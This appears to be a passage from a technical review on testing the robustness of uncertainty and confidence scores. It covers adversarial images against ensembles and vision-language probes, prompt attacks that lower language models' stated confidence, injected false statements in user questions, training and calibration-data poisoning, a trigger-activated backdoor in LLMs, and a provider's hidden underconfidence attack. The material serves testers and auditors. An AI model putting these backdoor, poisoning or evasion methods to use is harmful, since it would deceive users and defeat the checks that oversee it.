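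The search took only ten steps of 5/255 each, so two or three steps could use up the budget. Smaller steps, or ACE's method of halving a step that changes the label, would probably have worked better.

### The dispute over deep ensembles

Ledda and colleagues call deep ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested and Monte Carlo dropout the most robust. Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles resisted ACE better than a single network, and larger ensembles better than smaller ones. These results come from experiments that differ in almost every respect.

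| | Ledda and colleagues | Galil and El-Yaniv |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Lower all uncertainty | Invert confidence |
| Search | 150 small steps | One step, halved if needed |
| Images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| Comparison | Ensemble and dropout | Ensemble and single network |
| Main measure | Average variance and entropy | AURC |

Both findings could be true, because an ensemble may be weaker than dropout and still stronger than a single network. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested dropout, but on different architectures from their ensembles, so their results don't show which method is better.

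The choice of measure matters most. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the attacks lowered the ensemble's variance to about one millionth and the dropout networks' variance to about one ten-thousandth, from similar starting levels. This is likely because the ensemble always uses the same five networks, so the attacker can find a perturbation that makes them all agree. Dropout draws new random networks at prediction time, and some of those will still disagree. The ensemble's lower variance doesn't show that it ranks its predictions worse, but it would affect a gate with a fixed variance threshold between those two values.

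In Galil and El-Yaniv's white-box tests, a larger attack budget almost eliminated an ensemble's advantage over a single network, even though ACE takes only a single step. With a budget of 0.0005, the AURC reached 155 for an ensemble of five and 269 for a single network. The ensemble's confidence was still better than a random ranking, but the single network's was worse. With a budget of 0.005, the figures were 523 and 555, both close to the worst possible for models of that accuracy.

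The success of a black-box attack also depends on the substitute models. Attacks raised the AURC of an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks to 381 when the substitutes were other ResNet50 networks, but only to 291 when they had different architectures. Mixing architectures in the ensemble might therefore make it harder to attack. Obadinma and colleagues tested this with an ensemble that averaged the outputs of a ResNet and a vision transformer. They altered the images to lower only the transformer's confidence. The white-box version of this attack lowered the ensemble's average confidence from 0.920 to 0.637, but raised the ensemble's ECE only from 0.028 to 0.048.

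That small rise is misleading. Accuracy and average confidence can't differ by more than the ECE, so the ensemble's accuracy must have fallen from at least 89% to at most 69%. The attack preserved the transformer's labels but not the ensemble's. A tester who transfers an attack has to check the labels again on the final target.

The evidence supports using ensembles against attackers with very small budgets, but not relying on them against stronger attackers. To settle how ensembles compare with dropout, a tester would need to use the same architecture and data for both, run overconfidence and inversion attacks with many steps, and compare AUROC at each budget.

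### Detecting the attacks

Obadinma and colleagues tested three standard detectors of adversarial images. LID measures how an image's internal features are spaced relative to those of its neighbours. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the features lie from those typical of each class, and SpectralDefense analyses the image's spatial frequencies. The table gives each detector's AUROC for separating unaltered CIFAR-100 images from those altered by the black-box attacks on the ResNet-50.

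| Detector | Ordinary attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| SpectralDefense | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

All three detectors did worse on the attacks that preserve the label, and some results were close to chance. The overconfidence figures should be read with care because the median image in that attack needed only one query, so many images had hardly changed and there was little to detect. Testers should report detection only for images whose score moved by a meaningful amount.

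Detection also depends on the dataset and the search method. On traffic signs, SpectralDefense separated images altered by the white-box maximum miscalibration attack from clean images with an AUROC of 0.99, the same as for the ordinary attack.

A simpler check is to monitor average confidence, which requires no correct answers and may catch an attack on many images at once. The maximum miscalibration attack lowered average confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.916 to 0.502. The random attack has the same weakness because its targets are spread evenly between 0.01 and 1, and so average about 0.5. An attacker could avoid this check by altering few images or by choosing targets that match the usual distribution of scores.

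Inspecting the model's visual explanations is unlikely to reveal these attacks. Obadinma and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each prediction. The maps barely changed after the attacks, especially after the overconfidence attack.

### Regression, medical images and driving

A regression model predicts a number, and its uncertainty can be harder to raise than a classifier's. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) shows this with a linear model that has two input variables. Its predictive variance is the sum of the noise in the data and the uncertainty about the model's parameters. Changing the input can't affect the noise in this model, and the parameter uncertainty is small near the training data.

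Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the model's own variance is 0.01. To double the total, an attacker must raise the model's variance to 1.02, about a hundredfold. In a simple linear model, this variance grows with the square of the input's distance from the centre of the data, so the attacker would have to move the input about ten times as far out. A check for implausible inputs would probably catch that. Neural networks don't necessarily behave this way, and some also predict the noise level from the input, so an attacker can target that too.

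*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses adversarial search to improve uncertainty estimates. It keeps the scan unchanged and searches for alternative models that fit the training data but predict something different on that new scan, such as background everywhere. If a model that fits the data equally well labels a tumour as background, the original prediction should be considered less certain.

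*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) describes training on images with altered colours and small warps around object boundaries and thin structures. A tester could use similar warps as attacks. A test with the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel would miss them, because warps can change many pixel values by more than that.

The closest evidence for driving is Obadinma and colleagues' test on German traffic signs. The maximum miscalibration attack raised a ResNet-50's ECE from 0.019 to 0.419, with an average of 142 queries. They warn that if a model misreads a stop sign with false confidence, the car might not brake. They tested single images, without a vehicle. A car's software may process the same sign in many frames from different distances, so a tester would have to check whether one perturbation keeps working as the car approaches.

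## Testing models that generate answers

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, but a model that writes text can answer the same question with "racket", "a tennis racket" or a whole sentence. So the tester must decide which changes in wording count as a change of answer, and who judges whether an answer is correct.

### What counts as the same answer

Under the strictest rule, every character of the answer must stay the same. The tester then needs to judge each answer only once, because the verdict still applies after the attack. A looser rule lets the wording change as long as the meaning doesn't. This gives the attacker more options, but the tester has to judge the new answers too. If the judge accepts "a tennis racket" and rejects "racket", the mistake can look like damage to the confidence score.

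Many systems also pick each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same input can produce different answers without any attack. To keep the answer fixed, the tester can use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. If the deployed system picks at random, the tester should first measure how often its answer and confidence change between ordinary runs on the same input.

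The method of attack depends on the kind of confidence score. Token probabilities and probes of the model's hidden states have gradients, so an attacker with white-box access can use projected gradient descent (PGD). An attacker targeting a score based on agreement between samples has to generate several answers for each attempt. Stated confidence is part of the model's output text, so anyone who can query the model can ask for it.

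### An inversion attack that keeps every character

Khanmohammadi and colleagues applied the strictest rule to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested InternVL3.5-2B, Molmo2-4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B, whose names end with their size in billions of parameters. They took open questions from the GQA and VQAv2 benchmarks and yes-or-no questions from POPE. For each of the twelve model-benchmark pairs, they used 500 correct and 500 wrong answers. The attacker could change only the image, by at most 8/255 per pixel value.

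They attacked token probability and six other confidence scores:

- P(IK), for "I know", is a probe that reads the hidden states at the end of the question, before the answer begins.
- SAPLMA is a similar probe that reads them at the last token of the answer.
- CCPS measures how stable the answer is when small disturbances are added inside the model.
- CCPS-D is a version of CCPS with a gradient that the attack can follow.
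- FULL combines the individual scores.
- COUPLED is a probe restricted to the few directions in the hidden states that decide which token comes next.

The search works on one image at a time:

1. Record the model's greedy answer.
2. Take 15 PGD steps of 2/255 each, lowering the score if the answer is correct and raising it if the answer is wrong.
3. Consider only the images for which every token of the original answer leads its closest rival by at least one logit, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable. Keep the one with the most harmful score.
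4. Save it as an 8-bit image, generate the answer again, and reject the image if any character has changed.

The search may pass through images that change the model's answer, but it must end on one that doesn't. The changes to the image are small but sometimes visible. On a standard measure of perceived difference, they are about as large as those made by cropping two pixels and resizing the image.

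Before the attack, the median AUROC of the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83 in each of the twelve combinations. The label-aware attack lowered every median to 0.09 or less. Of the 84 individual results, 83 fell below chance. These are worst-case figures, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the most damaging altered version they had found for each image. Two smaller repeats with new questions and random seeds gave similar results.

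The label-free attacker lowers high scores and raises low ones. Deciding which scores are high without using the test data requires a reference from other data, which the researchers had only for P(IK) and SAPLMA. On these two scores, the attack lowered AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46 in all 24 tests. For InternVL on POPE, the AUROC of P(IK) fell from 0.80 to 0.26, close to the 0.20 that a full reversal would give. For Gemma on VQAv2, it fell from 0.71 to 0.46, well short of a full reversal. The researchers did not try a label-free attack on the other five scores, so the results don't show whether those scores would resist one.

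### Pairs with the same answer

To explain the one result above chance, Khanmohammadi and colleagues divided the pairs that AUROC compares into two groups:

attacked AUROC = w × A_same + (1 − w) × A_cross

Here w is the share of pairs in which the correct and the wrong answer have the same text. A_same is the AUROC on those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC on pairs whose texts differ. The formula is exact because it only regroups the comparisons.

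If both answers are "yes", their wording gives no clue to which one is wrong. Before the attack, the scores still helped distinguish correct from wrong answers in such pairs, with an average AUROC between 0.70 and 0.81. An attacker can reverse the ranking of a pair if the ranges of possible scores overlap. Suppose a correct "yes" has a confidence of 0.8 and a wrong "yes" has 0.4, and the attacker can move the first anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. The attacker can then rank the wrong answer higher by setting the first to 0.5 and the second to 0.6.

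The table compares the COUPLED score on POPE for two models.

| | InternVL | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with the same answer (w) | 0.498 | 0.525 |
| Share of those pairs with overlapping ranges | 0.998 | 0.359 |
| AUROC on same-answer pairs | 0.002 | 0.567 |
| AUROC on different-answer pairs | 0.002 | 0.467 |
| Overall attacked AUROC | 0.002 | 0.520 |

About half of the pairs have the same answer for both models. On InternVL, almost all of these pairs have overlapping ranges, and the attack reversed their order. On Molmo, only 36% overlap, so the attack could not change the order of the rest. Those pairs kept Molmo's overall AUROC just above chance, at 0.520 (0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467).

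The same score did worse on Molmo's open questions. The overlap was still low (44% on GQA and 38% on VQAv2), but only 5% to 7% of pairs had the same answer. The overall AUROC fell to 0.29 and 0.25. A tester who uses only yes-or-no questions could therefore overestimate how well a score resists attack.

Even the result on POPE is not much of a success. The AUROC was 0.67 before the attack, and its 95% interval after the attack is 0.483 to 0.557, which includes chance. A score based only on how often each answer text is correct would reach an AUROC of about 0.59, and no attack that leaves the answer unchanged can affect that score.

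COUPLED may have held up better on Molmo because the attack must not change the answer. The attack therefore has to preserve each token's lead over the alternatives, which limits movement in the directions that COUPLED uses. COUPLED also fell less than the other scores on Gemma, to between 0.18 and 0.34. But it fell to about 0.05 or less on InternVL and LLaVA, so using these directions doesn't protect a score in general.

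### The same words with different probabilities

If an attack leaves the generated text unchanged, the same token is still the most probable at each position, but its probability can fall, for example from 0.95 to 0.55. One could therefore object that the attack lowers the model's confidence in its answer, so a lower confidence score is accurate.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this by also limiting how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens could move. They measured the movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

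KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of token *i* before the attack and qᵢ is its probability afterwards. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The original attack moved these probabilities by as much as 2.6 nats. A limit of 0.2 nats is much tighter but still leaves some freedom. If only two tokens are possible, it lets a probability of 0.90 fall to about 0.62. A limit of 0.05 nats lets it fall to about 0.78.

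They then calculated how much of the original drop in AUROC remained when the attack was limited. For SAPLMA on InternVL and GQA, the unlimited attack lowered AUROC from 0.81 to 0.02, and the attack limited to 0.2 nats lowered it to 0.43. The second drop is 48% of the first. Across the twelve combinations, an average of 62% of the drop remained with the 0.2-nat limit, and every AUROC was still below chance. With a limit of 0.05 nats, 36% remained, and only four of the twelve AUROCs were below chance. For P(IK), the averages were 69% and 40%. These tests used 100 to 150 questions per combination.

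The best evidence against the objection comes from Gemma. Random changes of a single intensity level move its probabilities by 0.11 nats, so a limit of 0.2 nats allows little more change than ordinary image noise causes. When the model picked its words at random, its answers differed no more from the originals than ordinary runs differ from each other. Even so, 83% to 93% of the inversion remained. For the other three models, the limit was 22 to 68 times the effect of the same noise, and only about half of the inversion remained, so part of the damage to their scores depends on changes in the token probabilities.

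A further experiment left the image unchanged and instead shifted the model's hidden states in the direction that the attack moves them. This lowered the SAPLMA score by 0.15 to 0.51, depending on the model. A shift of the same size in a random direction changed the score by between −0.12 and +0.04. These results support the idea that the attack works by moving the hidden states in particular directions rather than by disturbing them in general.

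### Long answers

When every answer is long and different, no pairs share an answer and w is zero. To test this case, Khanmohammadi and colleagues asked three of the models to explain their reasoning, which produced answers with median lengths of 77 to 97 tokens. Molmo wrote fairly long answers without being asked. Keeping an answer of about 90 tokens identical is difficult, and only about 3% of the search steps succeeded. The table gives the AUROC before and after the attack.

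| Model | Token probability | P(IK) | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | 0.52 → 0.08 | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| LLaVA | 0.55 → 0.35 | 0.70 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.58 |
| Molmo | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.68 → 0.43 | 0.62 → 0.43 |
| Gemma | 0.63 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.38 | 0.60 → 0.40 |

Token probability carried little information about long answers even before the attack, and the attack reversed the signal on all four models. The two probes fell below chance on Molmo and Gemma but stayed above it on InternVL and LLaVA. The researchers could not explain this difference by model size, usual answer length or how much information the hidden states carried before the attack.

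The difficulty of keeping the answer fixed also does not explain the difference between the models, because the share of successful steps was the same for all four. But the final check rejected more candidate images for InternVL and LLaVA (about 12 and 16 per search) than for Molmo and Gemma (about 10 and 8). With only four models, this could be a coincidence, but it is still a reason to run a longer search before concluding that the probes on InternVL and LLaVA are more robust.

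### Who could carry out this attack

The attacker needs white-box access to the model and control of the image, and must run a new search for every image. No single perturbation worked across many images, and the altered images did not work on other models, whereas the attacks that Galil and El-Yaniv made on substitute classifiers did transfer. The result therefore applies most directly to models whose weights anyone can download. It doesn't show that someone who can only query a hosted model could do the same damage.

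The main tests also exclude scores that compare several sampled answers. An attack might shift these scores too, because even with the limit of 0.2 nats, the sampled answers of InternVL, Molmo and LLaVA changed more than they do between ordinary runs. A direct test would alter the image, draw new samples and recompute the agreement between them. The samples must be new because the attacker can't control which ones the deployed system will draw.

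### Lowering stated confidence by changing the text

An attacker without access to a model's weights can still change the text it receives. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the confidence that language models state as a percentage. Their main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with 200 multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions from each of three benchmarks. They measured confidence in four ways: asking for it directly, asking for it after step-by-step reasoning, asking for it separately for each step, and averaging it over several sampled answers.

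One attack deletes each word of the question in turn to find which deletions lower the model's stated confidence most. It then replaces the most influential words with synonyms, within a limit on how much the meaning may change. This lowered the confidence on 29% of questions. The average drop was 18.5 percentage points on those questions and 5.8 points over all questions. A cruder attack replaces, swaps or removes words at random and keeps the changes that lower the confidence. It lowered the confidence on 42.5% of questions, with an average drop of 7.6 points over all questions. On the larger models Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, the cruder attack lowered the average by just under 5 points.

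Attacks on the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, had a larger effect. Randomly changing words in the system prompt lowered confidence by 11.2 points on average, although Obadinma and Zhu tested this only with the two most robust ways of asking the model for its confidence. They also searched for strings of words that could be added to the system prompt to lower confidence on any question. The search starts with random words related to uncertainty, keeps the most effective strings and recombines them. The average drop was 10.3 points on Llama-3-8B but only 1.6 on GPT-3.5.

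The largest drop in confidence from these strings was 29.5 points, but in that test the model also changed every answer that was originally correct. Random words changed 82% of those answers while barely lowering confidence, so most of the changes came from the model being easily disturbed rather than from a successful search.

Changed answers are a problem for the whole study, because lower confidence is an improvement when a correct answer becomes wrong. The synonym attack changed 22% of the answers that had been correct, and the random word changes altered 42%. Obadinma and Zhu report that attacks aimed only at confidence still worked and did not depend strongly on changes to the answer. A prediction-preserving test would still need to check each answer and report the cases where it stayed the same.

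Stated confidence also changed little when Obadinma and Zhu progressively removed words from the questions. The average changed by less than 15%, even with most of the question gone, while the answers changed more often as more words were removed. A score that stays high without the question resists many attacks, but only because it barely depends on the input, much like a constant score.

They did not test overconfidence attacks, because the models' confidence scores were already so high that an attack could raise them only slightly. But even a small increase can push a wrong answer's score above a gate's threshold.

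Harmless rewording also changes the score. With Llama-3-8B, paraphrasing ordinary prompts changed the stated confidence on 34% to 92% of questions, depending on the benchmark and the way of asking. A tester should first measure this variation, using as many attempts as the attack does. Otherwise, a search that picks the lowest of many unstable scores could look more sophisticated than it is.

### Prompts that affect many kinds of score

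In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) compared 19 uncertainty scores under three changes to the input: earlier conversation, typing errors, and an added instruction to sound certain. They used Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They tested three of the scores only on Llama-3-8B because those scores need access to the model's internals.

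Bakman and colleagues used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Earlier conversation and one or two typing errors had little effect on most scores. The instruction to sound certain made many scores less useful, especially those based on token probabilities with GPT-4o-mini. They had used an automated search to find an effective wording of the instruction for that model.

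Scores based on how similar the sampled answers are to each other held up better. This result may not extend to semantic entropy, which also uses several samples. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If 70% of the probability falls on answers meaning "Paris" and 30% on answers meaning "Lyon", the entropy is 0.61. Bakman and colleagues use a version that weights each group by its token probabilities, and they class it with the probability-based scores. Testers should therefore say how a score combines its samples, not just that it uses several.

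The prediction rejection ratio measures only ranking, so the scores that held up in this study also need testing at the threshold the deployed system uses.

### When the attack targets the answer

An attack that aims to produce a wrong answer may raise uncertainty as a side effect. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who intercepts the user's question, for example through a malicious browser extension, and adds text to it before it reaches the model. They tested seven language models on general-knowledge questions that each model answered correctly without an attack.

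The added text was an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the subject, or a statement taken at random from another question. On average, these made the models answer 55%, 43% and 26% of the questions wrongly, respectively. The table gives the average token entropy on TriviaQA for three of the models, with the share of wrong answers in brackets.

| Model | No attack | Instruction | False statement | Unrelated statement |
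|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.28 | 0.75 (25%) | 0.33 (39%) | 0.48 (18%) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.19 | 0.51 (73%) | 0.22 (64%) | 0.25 (30%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.21 | 0.60 (43%) | 0.19 (69%) | 0.28 (24%) |

The instruction to answer incorrectly more than doubled the entropy on all three models. The false statement barely changed it, and on Phi-3.5-mini it lowered the entropy slightly while making 69% of the answers wrong. An attacker can therefore cause confident errors without targeting the uncertainty score. The two prompts probably differ because a model told to give a wrong answer spreads its probability among many possible ones, while a false statement supplies a specific one.

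Fastowski and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect the attacks from entropy and two related measures. Classifiers trained for a single known attack averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on the instruction, 0.87 on the false statement and 0.89 on the unrelated one. A single classifier for all three attacks reached only 0.59. The unattacked examples were all questions that the models had answered correctly, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise wrong answers rather than attacks. The low combined score is also surprising, because combining the three separate classifiers ought to give a better result. Both problems are reasons to repeat the experiment with ordinary wrong answers among the unattacked examples.

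*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) describes a defence that relies on the same side effect. One of its components rejects any prompt that produces entropy above a threshold, which the defenders set separately for each dataset. This check can catch attacks like the instruction to answer wrongly. It would miss an overconfidence attack, and an attacker could use it to block legitimate prompts by raising their entropy.

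Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, give an attacker more text in which to raise uncertainty. *Chatter Attack* (2026) describes an attack that wastes computing power by keeping such a model uncertain. The model's uncertainty normally falls as it approaches its final answer, and the attack counters this by searching for inputs that spread the probability more evenly over the possible next tokens. An underconfidence attack could use the same objective, although *Chatter Attack* does not target the uncertainty score. A tester should record whether the score covers the whole chain of reasoning or only the final answer, because an attack could make the intermediate steps more uncertain while leaving the final answer's token probabilities high.

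## Checking the training data, the calibration data and the provider

An attacker who can't alter a model's inputs may still be able to change its uncertainty scores by acting earlier. The scores depend on the training data, the downloaded or fine-tuned weights, the labelled examples used to set the gate's threshold, and the honesty of the company that runs the model.

### Poisoned training data

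Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning*, used it to create a region of false confidence around one chosen input. This input is unlike anything in the training data. An ordinary model would reject it for low confidence, but the poisoned model accepts it. Largely the same team attacked such inputs at test time in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Poisoning doesn't need to alter the test input, so a detector that looks for perturbed images would miss the attack.

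The poisoned examples also keep their correct labels, so someone who reviews them finds no labeling mistakes. Accuracy tests miss the attack because they use inputs from the classes the model knows, and performance on those doesn't fall. The experiments covered several image datasets and a COVID-19 misinformation detector, where an attacker might want one particular post to pass without review.

Testing on a general collection of unfamiliar inputs would reveal the false region only if one of them were near the target. A tester could instead list inputs that somebody might plausibly want accepted, and compare the model's scores on them with the scores from a model trained without the least trusted data source.

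Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, poisoned training data to change the size of conformal prediction sets. Their attacker doesn't know the victim's model or training data, but trains a substitute model on similar data. The attacker then alters a small share of images by at most 16/255 per pixel value and gets them into the victim's training set. The attacker designs the alterations to shrink or enlarge the prediction sets for chosen targets without changing the predicted labels.

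On CIFAR-10, the targets' sets held 2.0 labels on average before the attack. Poisoning 2% of the training data cut this average by 46% to 48%, close to the 50% that would leave one label in every set. Random noise in the poisoned images cut it by less than 32%. Against each of three existing poisoning defences, the attack still cut it by 34% to 39%.

Most predictions stayed the same, and overall coverage stayed close to the clean model's. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, explain why overall coverage is a weak check. The developer sets the threshold after training, using the poisoned model's scores, so average coverage is correct as long as the calibration data resemble the test data. Individual sets can still change a great deal, so a tester should compare set size and coverage by class or group.

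Scholten and Günnemann's defence splits the training data into 100 parts, trains a classifier on each, and scores a label by how many classifiers vote for it. One poisoned image can then affect only one classifier. With four poisoned training images, they could guarantee that 34% of the prediction sets would lose no labels. The average set held 3.18 labels, which is large for a ten-class task. Four images is also far fewer than in Li and colleagues' smallest attack, which poisoned 0.5% of the training data, or a couple of hundred images.

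### A backdoor that changes only the probabilities

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. A different team, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, built one that makes a language model unsure without changing its answer. The attacker needs a copy of the model but no knowledge of how its developer trained it:

1. Record the model's own answers to 2,000 multiple-choice questions with six options each.
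2. Add the trigger to half of the questions.
3. Fine-tune the model to keep giving the recorded answers. On questions with the trigger, also pull the probabilities of the six options towards equality.

Suppose the model chooses among six options, giving its answer a probability of 0.90 and each other option 0.02. The entropy is 0.49. With the trigger, the probabilities might become 0.20 and 0.16. The answer is the same, but the entropy rises to 1.79, almost the maximum for six options.

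The team tried three kinds of trigger: a short string placed before "Answer:", a change from "Answer:" to "The answer is", and instructions rewritten in the style of Shakespeare. With the short string, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. It also worked on three of the models when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the rate on Mistral fell to 76.8%. On medical exam questions, Mistral's rate was 57.2%, while the other three models' rates stayed high.

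These rates count any increase in uncertainty as a success, however small. A tester should also report how many answers cross the gate's threshold.

Accuracy tests miss the backdoor because the model answers about equally well with and without the trigger. A calibration test on ordinary prompts also misses it because those prompts don't activate it. The experiments only raised uncertainty, but an attacker could presumably train an overconfidence backdoor by replacing the equal probabilities with a target that puts nearly all the probability on the model's answer.

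The simplest check is to confirm that the weights match the original publisher's copy. For a fine-tuned model, the tester can ask the same questions in several ordinary wordings and compare how its confidence changes with how the original model's does. This could expose a trigger such as "The answer is", but it would almost certainly miss one that is an arbitrary string.

### Poisoned calibration data

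In conformal prediction, each calibration example gets a score for how badly its label fits the model's output, such as one minus the probability the model gave that label. These scores set a cutoff for new predictions. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) states the usual rule: with *n* examples and a permitted error rate α, the cutoff is the score at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. A new prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

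With 19 calibration scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and α at 0.1, the formula gives position 18, so the cutoff is 0.90. The table shows how altering a few scores changes the cutoff and the expected coverage on clean new cases.

| Alteration | Cutoff | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 90% |
| Three lowest scores set to 0 | 0.90 | 90% |
| Highest score set to 0 | 0.85 | 85% |
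| Three highest scores set to 0 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Lowest score set to 1 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Two lowest scores set to 1 | 1.00 | 100% |

Suppose a model gives a scan probabilities of 0.70 for normal, 0.18 for benign and 0.12 for malignant. With a cutoff of 0.90, all three labels enter the set. With a cutoff of 0.75, only "normal" does, and the warning of possible malignancy disappears. With a cutoff of 1, every set contains every label, so the sets carry no information.

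An attacker who can edit only the labels can produce similar changes. Replacing the true label of a hard case with the model's wrong prediction lowers that case's score, and mislabelling an easy case raises its score almost to 1.

A larger calibration set makes the cutoff harder to move. With 1,000 scores, the cutoff is at position 901, and setting the ten highest scores to 0 lowers coverage by only one percentage point. But this attack requires the ability to choose which scores to alter. In federated systems, several organisations compute scores on their own data and share only the results. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes dishonest participants who report all zeros to shrink the sets or all ones to widen them. If one participant in ten reports all zeros and everyone has similar data, coverage falls from 90% to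 about 89%. If that participant reports all ones instead, the cutoff rises to 1 and the sets become useless. Widening the sets this way requires a share of false scores of about α, so it is the easier attack when coverage is high.

Some corrections assume that the bad data arrive at random. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) cites one that replaces the permitted error rate α with α(1 − δ) when a share δ of the data comes from another source. With 5% contamination, a permitted error rate of 10% falls to 9.5%. This change is far too small against an attacker who sets the highest 5% of scores to 0, which lowers coverage by five percentage points. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) instead uses the most cautious cutoff that the clean data could have produced, given how much the attacker could have altered.

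Scholten and Günnemann also split the calibration data to protect them. In their test, they divided 1,000 CIFAR-10 images into 22 parts, computed a cutoff and a prediction set from each, and combined the sets by vote. They call this a majority vote, but their formula requires a label to appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets. Inserting, deleting or relabelling an image affects one part, and altering an image's pixels counts as two changes.

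In 93% of the combined sets, an attacker cannot remove any label with four or fewer changes. Four is the maximum for this design, because even a label in all 22 sets would fall below the required 18 after five losses. Adding a label is harder. A label that appears in two sets needs 16 more votes, and 87% of the combined sets could not gain a label after 15 changes. Coverage on clean data stayed at 90.2%.

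Poisoning the calibration data leaves the classifier unchanged, so it can't affect an accuracy test. A tester should recompute the cutoff from labelled data that the attacker could not reach, or measure coverage on such data. With 1,000 fresh cases, the standard error of measured coverage is about one percentage point, so a drop from 90% to 85% would be obvious but a drop to 89% would not.

### When the provider is the attacker

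*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Refusing them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender makes its model uncertain about them instead. The gate then sends them into a slow review with extra demands. Many give up, and the lender's records show caution rather than refusals.

Their attack, called Mirage, starts with an ordinary calibrated model and fine-tunes it. Outside the chosen group, training continues as usual. Inside the group, the model learns to match these target probabilities:

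- true class: ε + (1 − ε)/C
- each other class: (1 − ε)/C

Here C is the number of classes, and ε is the gap between the true class's target probability and that of each other class (it is not a perturbation budget). With two classes and ε at 0.2, the targets are 0.6 for the true class and 0.4 for the other. The prediction is still right, but any gate with a threshold above 0.6 defers it.

The table gives results for four of the five datasets. The last column is the gap between accuracy and confidence within the confidence bin the attack targets.

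| Task and targeted group | Group's share | Overall accuracy | Group's accuracy | ECE | Gap in bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment: under 35, low credit score, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7% → 91.8% | 93.6% → 93.7% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Income: married, in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0% → 84.9% | 76.3% → 76.3% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph: white men | 22.9% | 56.9% → 57.0% | 61.7% → 61.8% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.33 |
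| CIFAR-100 images: willows | 1.0% | 84.0% → 83.9% | 92.0% → 92.2% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.58 |

An auditor can detect the attack by measuring calibration on the affected group, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. Measuring accuracy on the same group would not reveal the attack. But the auditor also needs to know that the lender computed the scores honestly, and the lender may not want to hand over its model.

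Rabanser and colleagues solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The check has four steps:

1. The provider commits to a model, which prevents it from substituting another during the audit.
2. The provider runs the model on a reference dataset with known labels and proves that each output came from the committed model.
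3. It proves that it has sorted the predictions into confidence bins and added up confidence and accuracy correctly.
4. It proves whether the gap in every bin is below a public tolerance. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

Step 2 alone would not be enough, because a provider could honestly run a model that had been manipulated. Rabanser and colleagues prove that someone can build a network that matches an existing one everywhere except in a chosen region, where its raw outputs shift by chosen amounts.

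It is difficult to choose a tolerance. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might allow an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03. At 0.03, the attacked loan and income models would pass, while the two image models would fail even before the attack. Testing each bin is more sensitive, but unaltered predictions in the same bin can reduce the measured gap between confidence and accuracy. The loan applicants' target confidence was 0.6 and their accuracy was 94%, yet the gap in the bin was only 0.11. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to investigate, since models can be badly calibrated by accident.

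The rise in ECE also makes Mirage look easier to detect than it may be. Willows are 1% of the images, and changing the confidence of 1% of predictions can raise ECE by at most 0.02. ECE rose by 0.116, so the fine-tuning must have changed the model's confidence on other images too. A provider who avoided this side effect would raise ECE much less.

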